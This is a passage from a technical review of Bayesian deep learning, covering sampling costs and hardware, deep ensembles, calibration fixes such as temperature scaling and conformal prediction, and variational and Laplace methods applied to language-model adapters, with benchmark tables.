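*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) describes one way to avoid the matrix. It replaces a trained network with a linear approximation, so that drawing a posterior sample becomes an ordinary fitting problem, which the standard training algorithm can solve. This worked for an image classifier with 25 million weights and 1.2 million training images. To Antorán Cabiscol's knowledge, nobody had done Bayesian inference at that scale before without assuming some independence among the weights. The network in the table has 400 times as many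 weights.

### Did the available chips decide the outcome?

Some of these costs depend on the hardware. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. The main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poorly suited to multiplying large matrices. Progress came when researchers repurposed GPUs, graphics chips developed for video games and animation. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

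There are good reasons to think that hardware also put Bayesian networks at some disadvantage. A layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs. Fetching weights from memory is slow compared with doing arithmetic, so a GPU works best when it fetches them once and applies them to many inputs. Ordinary training does this by applying one set of weights to a batch of examples. The batch can be small and random, because the errors this causes tend to average out and only the final weights matter.

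Sampling suits AI chips less well than training one network does. Running ten sampled networks on the same inputs requires fetching ten sets of weights. Using random batches of data distorts the distribution being sampled, so the most accurate samplers use the entire dataset for every move. Each move also starts where the last one ended, so extra chips can speed up a move but can't compute several at once. AI chips save time by rounding numbers heavily, which can also interfere with sampling. Izmailov and colleagues had to run some low-temperature experiments on GPUs because TPUs didn't support the precision they needed.

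But their main experiment shows the limits of this explanation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo spent its time on the same matrix products as ordinary training, and the work divided neatly among 512 TPUs, but there was far more of it. Training one network took 256,000 consecutive steps on 80 images each, while a single chain took about 20 million steps on 40,960 images each. The chain had about 80 times as many steps, each 512 times as large. That gap comes mostly from the algorithm, and no plausible chip would close it.

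Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The essay's clearest recent example is capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about generative AI, where chips optimized for transformers, today's dominant design, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. The evidence for Bayesian networks is more direct, because researchers have built some that suit existing chips.

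*Sparse Uncertainty Representation in Deep Learning with Inducing Weights* (Ritter, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) describes a Bayesian version of an image classifier that takes up less memory than the ordinary one. For each layer, it stores the uncertainty in a 64-by-64 matrix, with a recipe for expanding that matrix into full-size weights. The Bayesian version stores 5.7 million numbers, compared with 23.5 million for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 categories, the ensemble form of the method was 76.0% accurate, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary network. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 19.7. A conventional ensemble was more accurate, at 79.3%, but less well calibrated.

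By 2021, a Bayesian network on a standard GPU could be smaller than an ordinary network, much better calibrated and about as accurate, so storage can't be the whole reason developers avoided Bayesian networks. Running time was still a problem, because the method has to expand the weights and run the network once for each draw.

Recent work has narrowed that gap as well. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), a small Bayesian transformer trained in about 8 minutes, compared with 7.7 minutes for the ordinary version. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same technique to build Bayesian components that take less storage than ordinary ones. The technique shrinks models much more than it speeds them up. Cutting the number of parameters by a factor of 7.7 shortened each pass through the data by only 15%, partly because the chip has fixed overheads that don't shrink with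 the model.

According to the report by Fortuin and colleagues, Yingzhen Li, one of Ritter's coauthors, argued at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar that Bayesian networks could already need fewer operations than ordinary ones, but that they would save time in practice only if they used GPUs better. Li added that the field had largely ignored designing algorithms and hardware together. If Li is right, some of what looks like bad luck was neglect, which researchers can correct on the chips they already have.

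A few companies are building different chips. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes a processor that takes the parameters of a probability distribution and outputs random samples from it. By summer 2026, Extropic had shipped a desktop test platform to early adopters (Extropic, 2026). In July it announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million (Extropic, 2026). *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, presents a chip by another company, Normal Computing.

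These are early products. Extropic's claim to use several orders of magnitude less energy than GPUs refers to a "Z1-like chip," not to the test chip that customers have. Extropic's *Z1T* proposes running the company's chips alongside the large installed base of chips for matrix products. To run a transformer, the company would average many samples into ordinary numbers, so the sampling chip would be running a standard network with less energy. Sampling a posterior over weights is harder, because that distribution depends on every training example. These chips are unlikely to help Bayesian deep learning catch up in the next few years.

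Amortized inference doesn't require sampling a network's full posterior. Its inference network is a point estimate trained on small random batches, so it runs well on the same chips as the rest of deep learning. If hardware partly explains why Bayesian deep learning has lagged, that part of the explanation doesn't apply to Scientist AI.

### Sampling for about the price of training

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that even sampling over weights has become practical. Their position paper, *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. They recommend training several networks normally and starting a chain of samples from each one. They report that with recent methods, the sampling takes about as long as the training, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. The whole procedure therefore takes roughly twice as long as training an ordinary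 ensemble of the same size.

They achieve this by giving up some of what made Hamiltonian Monte Carlo computationally demanding. They consider the accept-or-reject step inefficient for large networks, and they rely on many parallel chains, each exploring the area around its starting point, instead of a few long ones. They admit that nobody can guarantee such chains have reached the true posterior, but they argue that the samples give better predictions than other approximations.

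Their evidence includes three comparisons on image networks (log-likelihoods closer to zero are better).

| Network | Weights | Compared with | Log-likelihood: rival, then sampling | Other result: rival, then sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | −0.30, −0.26 | Accuracy 90%, 91% |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Deep ensemble | −0.99, −0.77 | Accuracy 77%, 77% |
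| Wide image network | 73 million | Weight averaging | −0.56, −0.31 | Calibration error 0.014, 0.005 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the probabilities improved. For the vision transformer, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct answer rose from 37% to 46%. In a separate test on a very small network, a single chain did as well as an ensemble of 35 and took less time.

This evidence is encouraging, but the authors picked the examples to support their position. Two of the three comparisons are from an earlier paper by Sommer and others. The third compares sampling with a single network made by averaging the weights from different points in training, which is usually easier to beat than an ensemble. The accuracies are also not the best available. The ordinary network that Ritter and colleagues trained in 2021, which was larger, scored 94.7% on the same ten-category task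 as the ResNet-18. It is not yet known whether sampling would keep its advantage over a rival trained with every standard technique.

Prediction is still slow because each answer requires running every sampled network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as long as running one network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They call it the main practical bottleneck and want researchers to find ways of compressing many samples into a few. A delay that large would make the method impractical for a guardrail that has to check every action of another AI system.

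The largest of the three networks has 73 million weights. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, had 175 billion, about 2,400 times as many. Sommer and Rügamer concede that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners, and they suggest sampling only a small part of a large model, as one team has done with adapters for Llama 3. They also say it is unclear how much this kind of uncertainty helps when a model writes open-ended text. They argue that any company able to train a model like GPT-5 could afford to store many copies of it. That may be true, but the company would also have to run all those copies to answer each question.

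## Deep ensembles and the benchmarks where uncertainty did not pay

Deep ensembles are a much simpler alternative to methods that sample a network's weights. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) found that the ensembles' uncertainty estimates matched or beat those of the approximate Bayesian methods they tested. Deep ensembles need hardly any new code, so they became the baseline for later methods, few of which have improved on them by much.

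### How a deep ensemble works

The recipe starts with a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities, which the usual classification loss already does. The developer then trains $M$ copies of the network on all the data, each with different starting weights and the examples in a different order. The prediction is a plain average:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend an ensemble of five networks. They also tried an older technique, training each network on a random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and random starting weights already made the networks different enough.

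Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Networks | Wrong top choice | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | −0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | −0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | −0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | −0.789 |

About half of the improvement in accuracy came from adding a second network. When networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters, larger ensembles were less certain. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular Bayesian approximation that randomly switches off parts of a single network for each prediction, still labeled some letters as digits with high confidence.

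### Do deep ensembles count as Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called deep ensembles non-Bayesian, citing an argument by the statistician Tom Minka. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the hypotheses being averaged is right. Some ensembles instead combine hypotheses into a model outside the original set, which helps when every hypothesis in that set is wrong.

Wilson and Izmailov (2021) argue in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that a deep ensemble is a rough way of computing the Bayesian average. With enough data, all the networks in an ensemble converge on the same function, as the posterior does. If a developer can use only 10 to 100 networks, random draws from the posterior may be nearly redundant, and it is better to pick good solutions that differ from one another. Training from different random starting points tends to find such solutions. Wilson and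 Izmailov add that every Bayesian method for deep networks is approximate, so being approximate can't disqualify ensembles from counting as Bayesian.

That is a good answer to Minka's argument, but the ensemble may still weight the networks wrongly. In the earlier example, networks A and B had posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the Bayesian forecast was 0.62. If random starts lead to each network equally often, a large ensemble will forecast about 0.55. The ensemble weights each network by how often training finds it, which may have little to do with the network's posterior probability. A guardrail built this way would give too little weight to an explanation that predicts harm if training rarely finds it.

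Izmailov and colleagues tested how close deep ensembles come to the posterior by comparing their predictions with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The ensembles came about as close as Langevin sampling and closer than standard variational inference. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used the same reference samples and found that several methods that explore only one region of the posterior came closer than a plain ensemble, and that ensembles of those methods came closest. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) derived deep ensembles and variational Bayesian methods from a single optimization problem over probability distributions.

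A competition at NeurIPS 2021 asked entrants to approximate the posterior as closely as possible by matching predictions from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on tasks that included photographs and medical images (*neurips bdl competition*). It drew hundreds of submissions. According to *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), all the winning methods covered several regions of the posterior, and the organizers concluded that ensembles should not be called a non-Bayesian alternative. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) reports that the first-place team won both tracks with an ensemble of variational networks.

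The competition showed that entrants could approximate the reference without 512 TPUs, but not that doing so was useful. The same kind of reference had done worse than a deep ensemble on corrupted images, so an entry that matched it perfectly would have had the same weakness.

Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian affects how we judge the field's record. If they do, the field's most dependable method came from researchers who weren't trying to approximate a posterior. If they don't, a simple baseline was competitive with methods from decades of Bayesian work. Either way, developers had little reason to put more resources into a more careful approximation.

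### Equal accuracy, very different probabilities

Developers had little reason to spend extra compute on ensembles because the best-known benchmarks ranked models by accuracy, the share of cases in which a model's top choice is right. Averaging several models' predictions can improve the probabilities in every case, but it improves accuracy only when it changes the top choice.

Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, and both are right 90% of the time. Classifier C always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, and classifier D always gives 90%. Their average log-likelihoods are

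$$C:\;0.9\ln 0.999+0.1\ln 0.001\approx-0.692$$

$$D:\;0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1\approx-0.325$$

Answering "50%" to every question would score −0.693. C scores only slightly better than that, but it would tie with D on an accuracy leaderboard.

Competing on accuracy can even make a network's predicted probabilities worse. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed an image classifier through training. Late in the run, its error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its log-likelihood got worse, so a team that wanted to win on accuracy would have kept training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident.

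Guo and colleagues also found a very cheap repair, called temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, $T$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This temperature acts on a trained network's outputs, unlike the one in cold posteriors, which acts on the distribution over weights. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second. Changing $T$ never changes the network's top choice, so accuracy stays the same. In the example, $T=3.14$ turns C's 99.9% into 90%, which makes C identical to D. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues cut one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

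Conformal prediction offers a guarantee for a similar amount of computation. Suppose a developer runs a classifier on 99 held-out examples, records the probability it gave to each example's correct category, and finds that the tenth-lowest was 0.15. For each new input, the system lists every category with a probability of at least 0.15. If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the probability given to its correct category is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the list will contain that category at least 90% of the time. This holds however badly calibrated the classifier is, although a poor classifier will produce long lists. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) calls conformal prediction the only framework that deserves to be called "distribution-free."

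The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 5% of cases are dangerous, the lists could contain the right answer in 94% of the safe cases and only 14% of the dangerous ones and still reach 90% overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data. This seriously limits the method's use as a guardrail, but an average guarantee is enough for many commercial uses.

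### What happened when the data drifted

Both repairs depend on new cases resembling the held-out ones. If C's accuracy fell to 60% on unfamiliar questions while its raw scores stayed the same, the repaired version would still assign 90% confidence. Its average log-likelihood would be −0.98, worse than the −0.69 it would get by assigning 50% to every question.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. They ran similar tests on news articles, online advertising and bacterial DNA. The table gives the median results across the damaged versions of two image datasets.

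| Method | CIFAR-10: log-likelihood | CIFAR-10: calibration error | ImageNet: log-likelihood | ImageNet: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | −1.12 | 12.7% | −2.91 | 10.2% |
| Temperature scaling | −0.87 | 4.9% | −2.84 | 7.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.77 | 3.4% | −3.05 | 4.3% |
| Variational inference | −0.82 | 6.4% | Not run | Not run |
| Variational, last layer only | −1.16 | 13.5% | −3.50 | 10.6% |
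| Ensemble of 10 | −0.65 | 3.7% | −2.45 | 3.2% |

Ensembles had the best log-likelihood on both datasets. Temperature scaling helped with mild damage but fell behind as the damage got worse, and it made results worse on the advertising data. Variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, so researchers who tested only on digits, as many did, would have chosen it, but Ovadia and colleagues struggled to make it work on larger problems.

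Every method got worse as the test data shifted further from the training data, and none was good enough to rely on. When Ovadia and colleagues mixed DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

Seligmann and colleagues repeated the exercise with more recent methods and natural shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations. For image networks, ensembles beat single-region Bayesian methods by a wide margin, and making each ensemble member Bayesian too helped only a little. But ensembles gave no benefit on two text tasks where the networks started from a pretrained language model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights end up in the same region of the posterior. They tried only one small language model, but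 most developers now start from pretrained weights, so ensembles, the best method of the 2010s, may not suit current practice.

### One larger network instead of several

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of using extra computing, running four copies of an image classifier or building one wider network. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar photographs. The two approaches also tended to help on the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on the original test and 0.76 on the new one.

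Across a large collection of single networks, performance on familiar images closely predicted performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, so they were no more robust to the shift than a single network that did equally well on familiar images.

Disagreement among the copies was also a weaker warning sign than researchers had assumed. It rose on shifted images, but so did each copy's own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual copies were equally unsure, and found that the copies disagreed by nearly the same amount on both. They show separately that exact Bayesian inference does produce extra disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. Their finding is therefore evidence against treating the copies as posterior samples, but it is little evidence about the value of a true posterior.

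Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling a network's width brought no improvement on images with medium or heavy damage. This differs from Abe and colleagues' result, but both can be right, because Abe and colleagues deliberately chose a larger network that matched the ensemble on familiar images, and simply widening a network may not achieve that. They admit that training such a network isn't always straightforward.

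A company with a fixed budget, though, will usually choose a single network over an ensemble that performs equally well, because the single network is simpler to run. Training a language model takes compute roughly proportional to its number of weights times the amount of text, so training several small models can take as much compute as training one large one. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles with a single larger model at equal total size and at equal training compute. In both comparisons, most ensembles predict text less well than the larger model, but the gap generally shrinks with scale.

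*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how far a developer can get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. Adding models to an ensemble gave a lower estimated limit on the loss than enlarging a single model. If frontier developers run short of good text before they run short of chips, they may adopt ensembles simply to get better predictions.

### Tests in which uncertainty guides a decision

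Advocates of Bayesian methods can answer that these benchmarks measured the wrong thing. Uncertainty estimates should be useful when someone acts on them, especially when data are scarce. Suppose that an uncaught mistake costs $20, having a person check an answer costs $1, and classifiers C and D both get 10% of questions wrong. C is so confident that its user never asks for a check and loses an average of $2 per question. D is less confident, so its user has every answer checked and pays $1 per question. A benchmark that measured these costs would rank D above C, even though they tied on accuracy.

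But temperature scaling would save C's user the same dollar. To show the value of a posterior, a benchmark has to use unfamiliar data or let the system choose what to learn next. Sequential decision tasks do the latter, because each choice affects what the system learns before the next one. Bayesian optimization is an established success on such tasks, though it usually uses Gaussian processes instead of Bayesian neural networks.

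Active learning is another test of uncertainty estimates. The system has a large pool of unlabeled examples and can get labels for only a few. A rule called margin sampling, which takes little compute, picks the examples where one network's top two choices are closest. A Bayesian rule called BALD picks those where networks drawn from the posterior disagree most. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and networks A and B give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 on one example and both give it 0.5 on another. Margin sampling, applied to their average, would pick the second example, whose label can't help decide between A and B. BALD would pick the first. In theory, distinguishing noise from ignorance should matter most in active learning.

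Recent tests mostly fail to show that advantage. In *probly* (2026), no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling on tabular data, and most didn't beat one trained on randomly chosen examples. Selecting examples by total uncertainty worked better than selecting them by ignorance alone. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they were better predictors. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched the ordinary network with margin sampling. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% for random selection, 62.8% for BALD and 63.4% for margin sampling.

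Results from the sciences are mixed. *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026) found that Bayesian selection generally did worse than simple uncertainty rules, although none of the active learning results differed from standard training by more than the margin of error. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) reports a clear success in predicting the properties of materials that control light. A network with a Bayesian last layer needed 935 labeled examples on average to reach the accuracy that random selection reached with 2,500. A deep ensemble did about as well but required training several networks each round. Labels for such materials usually come from physics calculations with very little noise. If that was so here, nearly all the uncertainty came from lack of knowledge rather than noise, which would help explain why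 the method worked so well.

These tests don't show whether disagreement between explanations is less useful than the theory suggests or current approximations measure it badly. The second seems at least as likely, because ensemble members are far from true posterior samples. It would also be better news for Scientist AI, but only if amortized inference can measure disagreement more accurately.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the most encouraging result for language models. It tests Bayesian versions of low-rank adapters, small sets of weights that developers add to a large model and train in place of the full network. In active learning, every Bayesian method except Laplace had a better log-likelihood than the ordinary adapters. Some of that gain may again come from better prediction rather than better selection of examples to label, since the Bayesian and ordinary adapters used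 different selection rules. The Bayesian methods also ranked in a different order than in earlier evaluations, so a team relying on the usual benchmarks could easily choose the wrong method for this task.

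## Variational and Laplace methods on language models

Bayesian deep learning has made its best recent progress on language models. Since 2023, researchers have fitted approximate posteriors to models with billions of weights, usually by treating only a small part of each model as uncertain. One team also trained complete language models with a variational method, using about as much compute as ordinary training.

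### What a variational method maximizes

A variational method searches a simple family of distributions for the member $q(w)$ that is closest to the posterior. It can't measure that distance directly, because the posterior is unknown. It can use the fact that the logarithm of the evidence $p(D)$ splits into two parts:

$$\log p(D)=\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\log p(D\mid w)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)$$

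KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the bracket lowers the last term by the same amount. Maximizing the bracket therefore moves $q$ toward the posterior, and the bracket contains only the likelihood and the prior.

The bracket is the expected fit to the data minus the divergence from the prior. In the earlier example, networks A and B fit the data equally well, so the first term is the same for every $q$. The best $q$ is therefore the prior, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which here is also the exact posterior. Putting all the probability on A, as ordinary training might, lowers the bracket by $\ln(1/0.6)$, about 0.51.

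For a large network, $q$ is nearly always an independent bell curve for each weight, which can't represent weights that have to vary together.

### How IVON keeps the cost near Adam's

Early variational methods adjusted the center and width of every bell curve by gradient descent. They did poorly on large networks, and some researchers concluded that a variational network could not be both accurate and well calibrated. Yuesong Shen and colleagues tried to refute this in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, which introduced an optimizer called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton).

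The standard optimizer for language models is Adam. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the slope of the loss and another of the squared slope, and it uses the second to set the size of the step. IVON replaces the squared slope with an estimate of the curvature, which sets both the step size and the width of the bell curve. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw weights $w$ from the current bell curves, which have means $m$ and standard deviations $\sigma$.
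2. Compute the slope $\hat g$ of the loss at $w$ on a small batch of data, as in ordinary training.
3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h=\hat g\,(w-m)/\sigma^2$.
4. Update the running averages $g$ and $h$, then move the means:

$$m\leftarrow m-\alpha\,\frac{g+\delta m}{h+\delta}$$

5. Set the new widths to $\sigma=1/\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}$.

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha$ sets the overall step size and $\delta$ is the usual penalty on large weights, which serves as the prior.

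Step 3 keeps the method's computation manageable. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature $h$, the slope at a distance $w-m$ from the bottom is $h(w-m)$. Multiplying by $w-m$ gives $h(w-m)^2$, which averages $h\sigma^2$, so dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives an estimate that averages $h$. A single estimate is noisy and can be negative, so IVON averages over many steps and adds a correction that keeps $h$ positive. With 10,000 examples and a negligible $\delta$, a weight with a curvature of 1 gets a width of 0.01, and one with a curvature of 0.01 gets a width of 0.1. The data constrain the second weight less, so its bell curve is wider.

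All this adds one random draw and a few multiplications per weight, which is very little computation compared with running the network. An earlier method with similar updates had to square the slope for each example separately, which roughly doubled the computation.

### GPT-2 and ImageNet

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, a language model design from 2019, on 49.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 26 million weights, on ImageNet. They compared their method with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

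| Network | Measure | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | Perplexity | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | Perplexity | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| GPT-2, 773 million | Perplexity | 13.0 | 12.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Calibration error | 6.6% | 2.2% |

Perplexity is a form of log-likelihood in which lower is better. A perplexity of 13 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among 13 tokens. For the largest model, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 7.7% to 7.9%. The gain is small, but before this paper no variational method had trained language models of this size from scratch, let alone beaten the standard optimizer.

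The comparison slightly favored IVON. Shen and colleagues tuned IVON's settings on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work. On ImageNet, plain gradient descent is a stronger baseline than AdamW, and its 76.6% accuracy cuts IVON's lead to less than one percentage point.

IVON can predict with the means $m$ alone, as a point estimate, or by averaging many networks drawn from its bell curves. On ImageNet, the means alone scored 77.3%, and averaging 64 networks raised this only to 77.5%. Averaging improved calibration much more, cutting the error from 3.5% to 2.2%. For GPT-2, averaging lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight networks. Shen and colleagues suspect that IVON does well partly because it steers training toward wide, flat valleys in the loss. If so, a developer could use IVON as a better optimizer and discard the posterior.

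These models are very small by current standards. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the largest GPT-2 run took about $2.3\times10^{20}$ operations. The 10-billion-weight model in the earlier cost comparison would take about 260 times as many. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at around $2\times10^{25}$ operations, almost 90,000 times as many as the GPT-2 run. Nothing in IVON's procedure would obviously fail at that scale, but a gain of 0.4 in perplexity on a 2019 design is weak evidence of how well it would work.

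### The Laplace approximation and why adapters make it affordable

The Laplace method leaves training alone and adds the uncertainty afterward. Near the trained weights $\hat w$, it approximates the log posterior by a downward-curving parabola:

$$\log p(w\mid D)\approx \text{const}-\tfrac12\,(w-\hat w)^{\top}H\,(w-\hat w)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of curvatures at $\hat w$, including the prior's contribution. The exponential of a parabola is a bell curve, so the approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. MacKay used the same approximation for neural networks in 1992.

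The Laplace method assumes that $\hat w$ is a peak of the posterior, but developers often stop training before reaching one. Antorán Cabiscol found that early stopping and other standard practices interfere with how the method sets its prior, and worked out corrections. The larger obstacle is the size of $H$, which has one entry for every pair of weights.

Low-rank adapters shrink the problem. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has a matrix $W_0$ of $4096\times4096$, or 16.8 million weights. Fine-tuning with an adapter keeps $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

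$$W=W_0+BA$$

At rank 8, $A$ is an $8\times4096$ matrix and $B$ is a $4096\times8$ matrix. Together they have $8\times(4096+4096)=65{,}536$ weights, 1/256 as many as the layer.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to adapters for Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta. The adapters had about 6 million weights in total, still too many for a full curvature matrix. The team therefore treated each thin matrix separately and approximated its curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the slopes at its outputs. For $A$, these measure $4096\times4096$ and $8\times8$. The larger one is as big as the original layer, which would cancel the savings, so they stored it in a compressed, low-rank form. The finished method used 1% to 5% more memory than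 ordinary fine-tuning.

### Large gains over ordinary fine-tuning, small gains over temperature scaling

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The results below are for a small version of Winogrande, a common-sense test with two answer choices per question.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 67.4% | 31.2% | −3.15 |
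| Ensemble of 3 adapters | 68.0% | 24.7% | −2.46 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 67.4% | 22.8% | −0.98 |
| Laplace, all adapter weights | 67.3% | 2.1% | −0.60 |

The ordinary adapter scored far below the −0.69 it would have got by always answering "50%," because it was wrong a third of the time and nearly always confident. The Laplace version gave almost the same answers but assigned them much more sensible probabilities.

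Temperature scaling, which isn't Bayesian, does almost as well as the Laplace method. Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data to choose a temperature, and gave Laplace the same examples for setting its prior. On Winogrande, ordinary fine-tuning had a log-likelihood of −2.75, temperature scaling −0.68 and Laplace −0.66. Laplace beat temperature scaling on all six tests, but by no more than 0.05. Laplace has a practical advantage when data are scarce, because it can set its prior from the training examples alone, using MacKay's evidence (the marginal likelihood).

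Laplace also improved calibration when the test questions were further from the training subject, but the remaining error was large enough to mislead a user badly. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, the model's calibration error on law questions was 35% with the ordinary adapter and 25% with Laplace.

### Variational rivals

*BLoB* (2024) introduced a variational alternative that learns a mean and a variance for each weight in $A$ during fine-tuning and treats $B$ as certain. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler method, which adds random noise to the weights of a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that leaves performance nearly unchanged.

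IVON also works with adapters. In a first test, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reported that IVON raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B by 2.8 points over AdamW. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) made a fuller comparison using the newer but smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives averages over six question sets similar to Yang's.

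| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | −1.74 |
| Laplace | 79.2% | 8.2% | −0.55 |
| BLoB, means only | 80.1% | 10.9% | −0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 sampled networks | 78.4% | 5.4% | −0.52 |
| IVON, means only | 80.8% | 13.3% | −0.80 |
| IVON, 10 sampled networks | 80.7% | 10.1% | −0.65 |

BLoB and IVON both improved accuracy and calibration when they predicted with their mean weights alone, but only IVON kept the accuracy gain when it averaged the predictions of sampled networks. IVON added less than 1% to the time of each training step. Laplace and the sampled version of BLoB gave the best probabilities but were slightly less accurate than AdamW. The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which might have closed most of the gap in the last two columns without changing the first.

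Cong and colleagues tested a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model solves in writing. They had it answer each problem 32 times and took the most common answer. This was right 66.9% of the time with AdamW and 68.7% with IVON, which drew its answers from four sampled networks. With 512 answers from 64 sampled networks, the improvement grew to 3.7 points. This is probably the strongest recent result for Bayesian adapters, because it is a gain in accuracy on free-form reasoning, which rescaling a classifier's confidence could not produce.

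However, the gain depended on removing the most uncertain weights. Before sampling, Cong and colleagues set to zero the 10% of adapter weights with the widest bell curves. They suggest that sampling those weights can damage the model. The need to remove them suggests that the bell curves describe them poorly.

### Sampling 218 million weights of Llama 3

In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024), Duffield, Donatella and colleagues at the chip company Normal Computing sampled a much larger set of weights. They fine-tuned the 218 million weights of Llama 3 8B's last attention layer on science textbooks, changing the weights directly rather than training an adapter. They ran ten copies in parallel and added random noise to each training step so that the copies would end up as approximate draws from the posterior instead of settling at its peaks.

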